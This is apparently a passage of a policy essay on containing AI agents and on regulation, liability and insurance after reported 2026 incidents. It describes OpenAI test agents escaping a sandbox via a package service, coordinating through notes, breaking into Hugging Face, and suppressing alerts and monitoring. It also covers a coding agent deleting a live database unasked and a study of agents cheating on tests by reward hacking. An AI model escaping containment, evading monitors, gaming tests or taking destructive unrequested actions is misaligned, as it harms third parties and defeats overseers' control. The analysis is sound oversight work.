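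A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has the same gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. The bill would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

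Incident reporting might have helped more if it had covered the escape in May. A reporting deadline would have changed little after the attack, because OpenAI went public a day after it learned that its agents were responsible. But an OpenAI team had already seen an agent reach the internet in late May. According to FPF, the June draft that FRONTIER grew out of counted incidents even if they caused no harm. Under a rule like that, a regulator could have heard about the escape weeks before the attack and suspended the tests. The regulator might also have been reassured as easily as OpenAI's staff, who saw no need to stop.

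Anthropic could not have reported its break-ins at the time because it did not know about them until it searched its records. A duty to confirm that a test environment is offline before each run would probably have prevented the break-ins. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was trying to add containment requirements of this kind to FRONTIER in response to the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

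These bills would have done little in the Melbourne gym case, because they concern frontier developers and very large harms, while the harm there was that someone lost a place on a waiting list.

### How rules can use security products

Regulation can work alongside security products like Nvidia's. A rule can leave the choice of product to the company, set a standard that several products meet, or require certification before anyone relies on a product.

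Car exhaust rules are an example of the first type. The US government limits how much of each pollutant a car may emit, and the manufacturer chooses the technology. An equivalent rule for AI would forbid agents under test from reaching any outside system, and inspectors would look for ways the agents could do so. The lab could comply using OpenShell, a rival product or its own software. But such rules depend on a good test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Some AI models can also tell when they are being tested, so inspectors would have to attack the sandbox themselves, not just watch whether the agents behaved.

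The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revises the National Electrical Code every three years, and U.S. states and cities write it into law. A similar code for agents could require rules enforced outside the agent's process, no network access by default, and credentials that the agent never holds. OpenShell and its free rival Nono might both meet these requirements. The code could also specify settings. For example, it could require that before an agent touches real records, companies switch OpenShell from logging violations to blocking them.

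The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft carries passengers. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed similar testing of frontier models for four kinds of risk, including cybersecurity and loss of control, and would let the government block or reverse their release. A regulator could also certify the sandboxes used to contain AI agents. An accredited laboratory would attack each sandbox, and AI companies could run dangerous hacking tests only in those that withstood the attack. This would supply the outside evidence about OpenShell and Sentry that is still missing.

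Certification is slow, and Nvidia updates OpenShell often, so the approved version might soon be out of date. The delay seems worth accepting for the few labs that run hacking tests on their strongest models, since a failure there harms people who had no part in the test. Certification would be excessive for a shop whose agent summarises complaints, and following a named standard would be enough.

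Some Republicans already support such rules for the government's own computers. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the AI INSIGHT Act would help federal agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit each one to the access its job requires, monitor it, and shut it off if necessary. An agency would probably buy a security platform to do this.

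### Objections

**Rules age quickly.** Amodei used to make this objection. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported only transparency rules at first. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough to regulate. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backs FRONTIER, still thinks it hopeless to write perfect rules and freeze them. In remarks quoted by Capitol Releases, he calls for competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

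Congress can avoid much of this problem by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the technical detail to an agency. The June draft's audit and transparency duties would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The computing threshold is harder to keep up to date. As developers learn to do more with less computing, a model below 10²⁶ operations may become as dangerous as one above it is today, so the agency would need the power to change the number.

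Regulators' lack of expertise is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one framework's requirement for checks before release would be only as binding as the agency's capacity allows. Karpf's point about pay also applies to civil servants. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, far more than most federal employees earn.

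The small number of frontier labs makes this easier to solve. The same institute counts roughly five, and suggests that a government team could test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build such a team. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also prefers government testers, because private ones lack the capacity and security clearances. His American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, and the review could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. That would protect companies from a slow agency, but an overworked agency would let models through unexamined.

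Skilled regulators also need independence. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that can block a model can also use that power to threaten companies it dislikes or favour those it likes. Amodei's proposal calls for safeguards against political favouritism, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process. Courts could correct some abuses, but a model may no longer be at the frontier by the time a lawsuit ends.

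Compliance favours large firms because they can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than start-ups can. The thresholds are meant to reduce this advantage. Few companies can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that under the original FRONTIER Act, companies that only use other people's AI tools would have the lightest duties.

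The objection is strong against less careful proposals. Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington, for example, wants AI companies to obtain a federal charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that even companies worth less than $1 billion would need one, and that her framework does not define "AI company".

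The industry mostly objects to having to follow 50 sets of state rules. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions. Still, conflicting rules do impose costs, and all three bills would leave those costs in place by letting states pass stricter rules.

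**National rules only partly bind foreign rivals.** A country can regulate what foreign companies sell within its borders, as the EU does, but it can't inspect a laboratory in Beijing or recall a model that anyone can download. This limit is a bigger problem for a slowdown than for containment rules. A lab that checks whether its test environment is offline loses very little of its lead, but under the SAFE draft's limits on the growth of capabilities it could lose much of it. American law could have covered the known break-ins of 2026 whatever China did, because they came from American labs.

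### Institutional reform and resilience

In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a middle position, favouring institutional reform and societal resilience. They expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve.

Resilience is society's ability to absorb an attack or accident and recover from it. Hugging Face, for example, found the intruders with its own tools before anyone at OpenAI knew what had happened. Better defences of this kind work against any agent, including foreign ones outside the reach of American law, so they partly answer the last objection to regulation.

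An AI agent can break into an organisation that has never adopted AI, and many organisations are less well defended than Hugging Face. This weakens the argument that if AI changes society only gradually, an 18-month wait for the SAFE AI Act's main duties is tolerable and a legal limit on the growth of capabilities looks premature.

Another bill in Congress, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a national board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent more, according to ExecutiveGov. This would be a modest reform. The board would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face liability because of its findings, which might make companies more willing to talk to it. But it could investigate only the incidents it heard about, so it would work better alongside a legal duty to report them.

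## Which failures the platform would and would not prevent

Nvidia thinks better containment could have stopped the July attack. According to ETV Bharat, Justin Boitano, the company's vice president of enterprise AI, said at the September launch that the platform "could have stopped the breach" if labs had been using it to evaluate models. He qualified the claim with "From what we know", which is sensible because each incident had its own causes and OpenAI's had several.

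### OpenAI's breach with the platform installed

OpenAI's agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The service was connected to the internet so that agents would not have to contact public websites directly. If an OpenShell policy had listed the service as a permitted destination, the agents could still have sent it requests. A rule allowing only downloads would probably have kept them from leaving notes for one another there. It might not have stopped them from exploiting an unknown flaw, because OpenShell only checks requests against a policy, and a permitted request can still trigger a fault.

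OpenAI tried a partial version of this. On 5 and 6 July, its staff removed the agents' shared credential from new runs, blocked the parts of the service with known flaws, and limited the types of request agents could make. According to OpenAI, agents reached the internet through a different flaw a day after the tests resumed.

Nvidia's guidance for labs is stricter and allows no communication by default. If OpenAI had followed it and installed the packages in advance, the agents would have had no service to attack. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy, a server that fetches and stores outside material, was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI has since removed the package service from the environment where its agents run. So Boitano is probably right about a platform on its strictest settings, but OpenAI could have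 cut the same connection without an Nvidia product.

Sentry is meant for agents that defeat the software, and OpenAI already had a comparable second line of defence. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, and OpenAI's network controls still blocked it from the internet. The agent then got around those controls through the package service. A DPU on the agents' own server might have done no better, because the traffic was going to an approved internal address. It might have detected the volume of traffic, though, since the agents had sent enough to knock the service offline on 4 July.

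### Five types of failure

The known incidents involve five types of failure, and enforcement outside the agent helps with some much more than others.

- **Misconfigured boundary:** someone meant to close a path and left it open.
- **Access granted too broadly:** the boundary works as configured but allows more than the task needs.
- **Flaw in the containment software:** the policy is right, but the software fails to enforce it.
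- **Alarm nobody acted on:** a tool or a person noticed the problem, and the agents kept running.
- **Harm done with permitted access:** the agent causes damage using only what it was allowed to use.

| Incident | Type of failure | Would enforcement outside the agent have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Misconfigured boundary | Yes, if the exercises had run inside a sandbox that blocks the internet by default |
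| Deletion of PocketOS's database | Access granted too broadly | Only with a narrow policy or a narrower credential |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet in July | Flaw in the containment software | Yes, if the policy had cut off the package service; otherwise doubtful |
| OpenAI's warnings in late May and on 27 June | Alarms nobody acted on | Yes, if violations had triggered quarantine automatically |
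| OpenAI's agents leave notes for one another in May | Harm done with permitted access | Probably, if the policy had allowed only downloads |
| Melbourne gym booking | Harm done with permitted access | Only if somebody had thought to forbid the change |
| Meta's break-ins, OpenAI's agents on government websites, OpenAI's September escape | Too little is public | Unknown |

These incidents may not be typical, because the well-described cases are mostly those that harmed an outsider or that a company chose to publish. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to look for the root causes of the worst ones.

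The platform is most likely to prevent failures caused by misconfigured boundaries. OpenShell blocks every destination that the policy doesn't list, so an operator who forgets a setting leaves the agent offline. In Anthropic's exercises, a mistake left the agent online. But operators can also misconfigure OpenShell, and models are getting good at finding such mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a computing system shared by many users. One model found a misconfiguration that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The attack took five steps and cost less than £150 to find, and AISI thought routine review would probably have missed it. Defenders can run the same search before an agent does.

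The usefulness of an alarm depends largely on its speed. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI promised after the breach to alert staff within 30 minutes. That would have been fast enough in June, when the agents worked for another two weeks before breaking into Hugging Face, but too slow for PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. Automatic quarantine could act in time in both cases, provided that Sentry flagged the behaviour as a violation. It would also remove the human judgement that failed at OpenAI. However, a false alarm would halt legitimate work, and operators who see many of them may loosen the rules.

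### The database deletion and the problem of choosing a policy

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses depend on. In April, one of its coding agents, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database during a routine task. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

The database ran on Railway, a cloud provider. The best account comes from Railway itself, which had an interest in how the story looked. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found a credential stored on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion request. Nobody had asked for a deletion, but the agent had decided that it would help fix an unrelated problem. Press reports said the backups were destroyed too, but they had only disappeared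 from Railway's interface, and the company later restored all the data.

Railway issues credentials that cover a whole account, one workspace or a single project. The agent found one that covered the whole account. A narrower credential would have been enough, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the broadest access.

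OpenShell could have stopped the deletion at several points. If the credential was in a folder that the policy didn't list, the kernel would have kept the agent from reading it. If the policy didn't list Railway's address, the supervisor would have refused the request. But a coding agent may well need to manage the service that hosts its code, and Railway received deletions and routine changes at the same address. In that case, somebody at PocketOS would have had to write a policy rule that distinguished deletions from routine changes, and nobody there had used the narrower credential that Railway already offered.

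Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, raised this problem when Nvidia launched the platform. He called the platform a "step in the right direction" but asked what a good policy would be. He told ETV Bharat that an agent needs real access to be useful, and that giving it only the minimum is "tricky and non-trivial".

One reason is that the operator has to predict what the agent will need, but people use agents largely because agents can work out for themselves how to reach a goal. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so an engineer can list the files and connections it needs. A coding agent might fix a fault by changing one line, updating a library, or altering how the database stores its records. A policy written for the first fix would block the other two.

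Whether an action is harmful can also depend on the system it affects. Developers routinely delete test databases, but deleting a live one can be disastrous. Abdelwahab points out that a person knows the difference between a test system and a live one even where the interface treats them alike, while an agent often doesn't. A policy can reflect that difference only if somebody has labelled every system correctly.

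An agent's needs may also change while it works. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that OpenAI relied on a judgement, made at the start of the test, about the model's intentions. He thinks each new capability an agent acquires should prompt a fresh decision about its tools and whether the task should continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). OpenShell could carry out such decisions because it lets operators change network rules while an agent runs, but a person or another program would still have to make them.

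Fernandes's objection limits what the platform can guarantee, but a rough policy can still be useful. PocketOS could have forbidden deleting the live database without knowing the minimum access for every task. Owners can usually name a few disasters in advance, and a rule against each is much easier to write than a complete list of what the agent should do.

Railway's remedy requires even less foresight. Its website had always held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API had carried them out immediately. Railway now applies the delay to both, which limits the damage from an agent with far too much access, whatever the agent's reasons. The delay helps only with reversible actions, though, and nobody can undo a leak of private data or a break-in at another company.

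### What restriction costs

PocketOS could have given its agent anything from no access to Railway to complete control. Each extra permission saves the staff some work but makes another kind of accident possible. With no access, the agent could write code, but a person would have to deploy it. With access to a test system, it could also try out its changes. With permission to update the live system, it could repair a fault overnight, but a bad repair could take the site down. Full access let it do all of this and also delete the database.

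Asking a person to approve risky actions is a reasonable compromise if the requests are rare. An agent that takes hundreds of steps may send so many requests that its owner approves them without reading them, in which case they slow the work and add little safety.

OpenAI faced the same choice on a much larger scale. Before July, its controls "balanced security and utility", in its words, because some tasks needed web browsing or software packages. After the attack, it blocked all outgoing connections, then began to restore access task by task. A lab can block all outgoing connections for a while, but its agents then can't do some of the work it wants from them.

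The time an agent is allowed to work is also a form of access. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work on the hacking tasks, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. A lower time limit would have reduced the danger, but it would also have made the agents worse at hard problems, and persistence on those problems is much of what customers pay for.

### Whether boundaries hold as models improve

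Even a well-chosen policy depends on software to enforce it, and models are quickly getting better at finding flaws in software. AISI measures this by how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task models could finish with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months, or growing less than threefold a year. In February, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Newer models have since beaten the faster trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

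Tests on real systems support the same conclusion. Irregular, which tests models for hacking ability, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges built on such systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, had solved 34 (15%).

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no planted route for the attacker to find, and it had many of the protections a careful company would use. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

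| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In the spring, models had only begun to finish AISI's smaller and weakly defended network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, and GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

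Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team watching it, and an important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The software lacked updates from September onwards. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. However, AISI thinks the models would have done even better with a bigger budget or human guidance.

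Zero Energy tested models on a company network, not in a sandbox, so it doesn't show that these models could escape from OpenShell. A company network has many services that must accept connections from one another, and an attacker needs a weakness in only a few. A well-built sandbox gives an agent far less to attack, mainly the supervisor and the kernel. The test also didn't penalize setting off alarms, whereas a sandbox with automatic quarantine might isolate an agent after the first alarm.

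It does weaken the argument that a boundary is safe because experts have hardened it. The models did original security research, building and repairing their own tools, which adds to the worry about unknown flaws in OpenShell's supervisor. A setup error by AISI also gave the models an advantage, even though specialists built the network and Britain's national cyber agency helped to review its design. Companies with less expertise will make such errors more often.

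AISI told the models to break in, and most deployed agents have no such instruction. Better hacking ability leads to more escapes only if agents keep trying to escape. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. If that holds outside OpenAI's tests, the model most able to break a sandbox could be less likely to try. A lab that relied on this would again be depending on the model's behaviour, and Nvidia designed its platform to avoid that dependence.

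### People who attack with agents

OpenShell enforces whatever policy its operator writes, so it can't restrain an operator who wants the agent to attack someone. Tom's Hardware made this criticism when Nvidia launched the platform, noting that the industry's debate about rogue agents hardly addressed criminals with powerful tools.

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in such attacks since September. Attackers were pairing software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Some victims lost services and others had intruders in their systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

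The NCSC found that the attackers used familiar weaknesses, but that their attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC warned that agents can find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. Organisations can defend themselves by ordinary means, such as taking systems off the public internet, installing updates within hours and protecting administrators' accounts.

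The platform does help with one kind of malicious use. If an outsider hijacks a company's own agent, for example with commands hidden in a document, the agent still can't do anything its policy forbids.

### Models that nobody contains

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it without a sandbox. Some of the people who do this will be criminals, and others will be careless.

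This matters more as open models improve. In 2025 they trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months, according to AISI. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, now puts the lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in early September, so his estimate would put that between January and March 2027. It could take longer. AISI warned earlier this year that its figures did not predict whether open models would reproduce the most recent jumps in ability.

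If Haigh is right, Nvidia's platform could work perfectly in every frontier lab and still prevent only a shrinking share of the danger.

### Cheating inside the sandbox

An agent can also do its job dishonestly without crossing any boundary. For example, it can reward hack, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

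Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade the agent to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them. An agent could comply by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, but making the faulty test pass required cheating. Agents could cheat using only their permissions to read and write files, run the tests and submit their work, so a sandbox that enforced those permissions would not have blocked the cheating.

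When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the habit did not always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in these networks.

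Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the check had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Agents also started cheating more readily when they were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which some of them may have taken as permission. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it would be wrong to rank the companies on this result.

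Containment could slow the spread by keeping agents from seeing one another's work. But teams of agents are useful because they build on each other's results, so a company that isolates them gives up much of the benefit. Vaid suggests a remedy that loses less of that benefit: accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

Cheating inside the boundary can also lead to attempts to get out. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards in training by exploiting faults in their test environment, which reinforced this behaviour. One agent copied the hidden answer to its task and received full credit. The model behind most of the July attack probed its surroundings more and more during one training run. A perfect sandbox would have kept these agents in, but training would still have reinforced the cheating.

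### Imperfect layers

Defenders of the platform can accept most of this and still want labs to install it. A lock is worth having even if some burglars can pick it. Suppose that an agent has to get past three controls, and that each fails to stop 10% of attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. None of the three controls is reliable alone, but together they stop nearly everything. OpenAI drew this lesson from the July attack. OpenAI's technical report advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust, and calls for several that overlap and work independently. Anthropic is taking the same approach by adding OpenShell and BlueField to its service for running Claude agents, Tom's Hardware reports.

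It is difficult to keep the controls independent. If defeating the first control raises an agent's chance of defeating each of the other two to 50%, its chance of defeating all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 40. OpenAI's agents gained such an advantage. Inside the company's own systems, they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This is a good argument for Sentry's separate processor. It is also an argument against buying every layer from one supplier, since the same engineers may repeat a mistake in more than one layer.

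Fernandes would add layers of a different kind, with companies continuing to invest in alignment while other researchers build systems for when a model misbehaves anyway. Each kind of work makes the other more effective, because alignment reduces the number of harmful attempts and containment reduces the share that succeed.

How much failure is tolerable depends on who is harmed. A shop whose agent gets past its controls once in 1,000 attempts can restore its records from a backup. At the same rate, if 1,000 agents in a lab's hacking test each make one attempt, about one will get out, and it may reach systems whose owners never agreed to the test.

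## Whether liability law can replace new rules

If a lab's escaped agents damage people's systems, those people can sue the lab. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the threat of such lawsuits is the best protection available. Three days after Amodei's September essay, Bessent told a House committee that safety depends on creators being liable "for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Huang, who wants the authorities to apply existing law, warned that a lab unable to contain its experiments could face civil and even criminal liability.

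The idea has a sound basis in economics. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and no official needs to know which sandbox works best. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed when this is enough in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared liability with safety regulation on four points:

- whether companies or the government know more about the risk
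- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether it might escape being sued
- what each system costs to run

### Knowledge, lawsuits and costs

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company understands its risks better than a regulator would. Labs do hold most of the information. In August a coalition of states had to ask OpenAI for its records on the unreleased model, its internal reviews and its use of ExploitGym (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena.

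But a lab can hold the records and still misjudge the risk. OpenAI's staff missed more than seven weeks of warnings, and Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until September. A company that underestimates a danger will spend too little on preventing it, however much a court might later award. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) includes a case where a safety standard can correct companies' mistake because the regulator knows something about the risk that they don't. A body like Britain's AISI, which tests models from several labs, may well know things that no single lab does.

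A victim also has to notice the harm, trace it and decide to sue. KQED reported that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own test. Hugging Face could not have named a defendant when it shut the intrusion down. It does not appear to have sued since, though according to Tom's Hardware it would probably have sought damages if Nvidia had already owned the company.

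Courts also limit which losses can be recovered. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income through negligence claims when they had suffered no injury or property damage. If agents knocked out an online service for a week, many businesses that rely on it might be unable to recover their lost income for the same reason.

Liability has a cost advantage over regulation. Shavell (2012) points out that regulators check companies whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts examine a company's conduct only after harm. This matters a great deal for ordinary businesses, since no inspector could check the settings of every shop that uses an agent, but much less for the handful of frontier labs. A trial over the July attack would also be expensive, because the evidence includes more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

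### A precaution that a lab would not buy

Ability to pay is the most serious problem when the possible harm is very large. Take a hypothetical lab whose agents have a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm in the coming year. For $0.6 billion, the lab could cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall by

(0.01 − 0.005) × $200 billion = $1 billion

so the precaution is worth its price to society. But suppose the lab could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. Its own expected saving would be

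(0.01 − 0.005) × $50 billion = $0.25 billion

A lab that considered only its legal bills would not spend $0.6 billion to save $0.25 billion.

Shavell's 1983 model gives the general rule. A company that minimises its own costs chooses the spending on care, x, that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, q is the chance of a lawsuit if one happens, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. Society's cost is x + p(x) × h. The company's cost equals society's only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. In the example, the lab would buy the precaution only if it expected an accident to cost it at least $120 billion. Even a lab with $200 billion in assets would refuse if it put the chance of being sued after an accident below 60%.

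The $50 billion limit may be too low for the biggest labs, which Tom's Hardware says are probably worth hundreds of billions. Their owners could lose all of that value after a disaster, through lawsuits and lost customers, so they have more reason to be careful than the example suggests. The limit is far more realistic for smaller developers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's point to AI legal services, which often come from young companies with little money. No company could pay for the worst outcomes that some researchers fear.

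In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use both regulation and liability, because the regulatory standard sets a minimum and the threat of a suit pushes companies with riskier projects above it. Liability adds nothing only when that threat is very weak. In his 1984 article, he favours leaving everyday accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

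By these criteria, liability works fairly well for ordinary business use of agents. The harm is usually limited, the victim often knows whose agent caused it, and the company can often pay. Liability will miss harms too small to take to court, such as the loss of a place in a gym class. Hacking tests on a lab's strongest models are closer to the activities that Shavell would regulate, because they could cause very large harms that are hard to trace.

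### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could fix the lab's incentives in the example. If the lab had to insure the full $200 billion, an insurer would need to charge at least $2 billion for the year to cover its expected loss. The precaution would lower that to $1 billion, so the lab would spend $0.6 billion on it to save $1 billion in premiums.

Lower premiums encourage a lab to take a precaution only if the insurer can check that the lab has taken it. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays the same and the lab has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers try to reduce this problem by inspecting customers, making them bear part of each loss, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety rules. Some insurers have failed to do so because they underpriced risks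 to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most where a catastrophe would hit people other than the company's customers, as it would if a lab's agents escaped. He doubts the market will provide such cover on its own. He proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a specialised insurer they own jointly. A lab could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from a bigger market.

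Insurers would find it difficult to price the cover because they have little history of losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to fill this gap by estimating losses from records of what an agent does, where it runs and what its customers could lose. That may work for common accidents, but it is much harder for an event that has never happened. The size of the cover is another obstacle, since the US nuclear industry's compulsory scheme provides roughly $16 billion per accident, far less than the $200 billion in the example.

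Insurers already sell policies specifically for AI, according to *Acting with AI* (2026). These policies should be more useful to a shop or a software company than to a frontier lab. An insurer could, for instance, charge a business less if its agents cannot delete live records.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is testing how far existing law reaches. His suit, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

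Bonta argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment, the Los Angeles Times reports. He also relies on other incidents that OpenAI itself reported. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That figure counts losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. In October, OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

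To win its nuisance claim, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares. That may be difficult, because the known damage from the July attack was limited and fell mostly on one company. But Bonta argues, according to IBTimes UK, that unsafe testing puts companies, public bodies and anyone online at risk, and that its benefits to society do not justify that risk.

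The deception claim looks easier to prove. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its testing ran under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has since disclosed that it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests that led to the attack. The state would still have to show that the assurances were likely to mislead people. But winning this claim would punish OpenAI mainly for what it said, and another lab could avoid the same claim by promising less.

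OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta's office says the company has left detailed questions unanswered. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the case in November.

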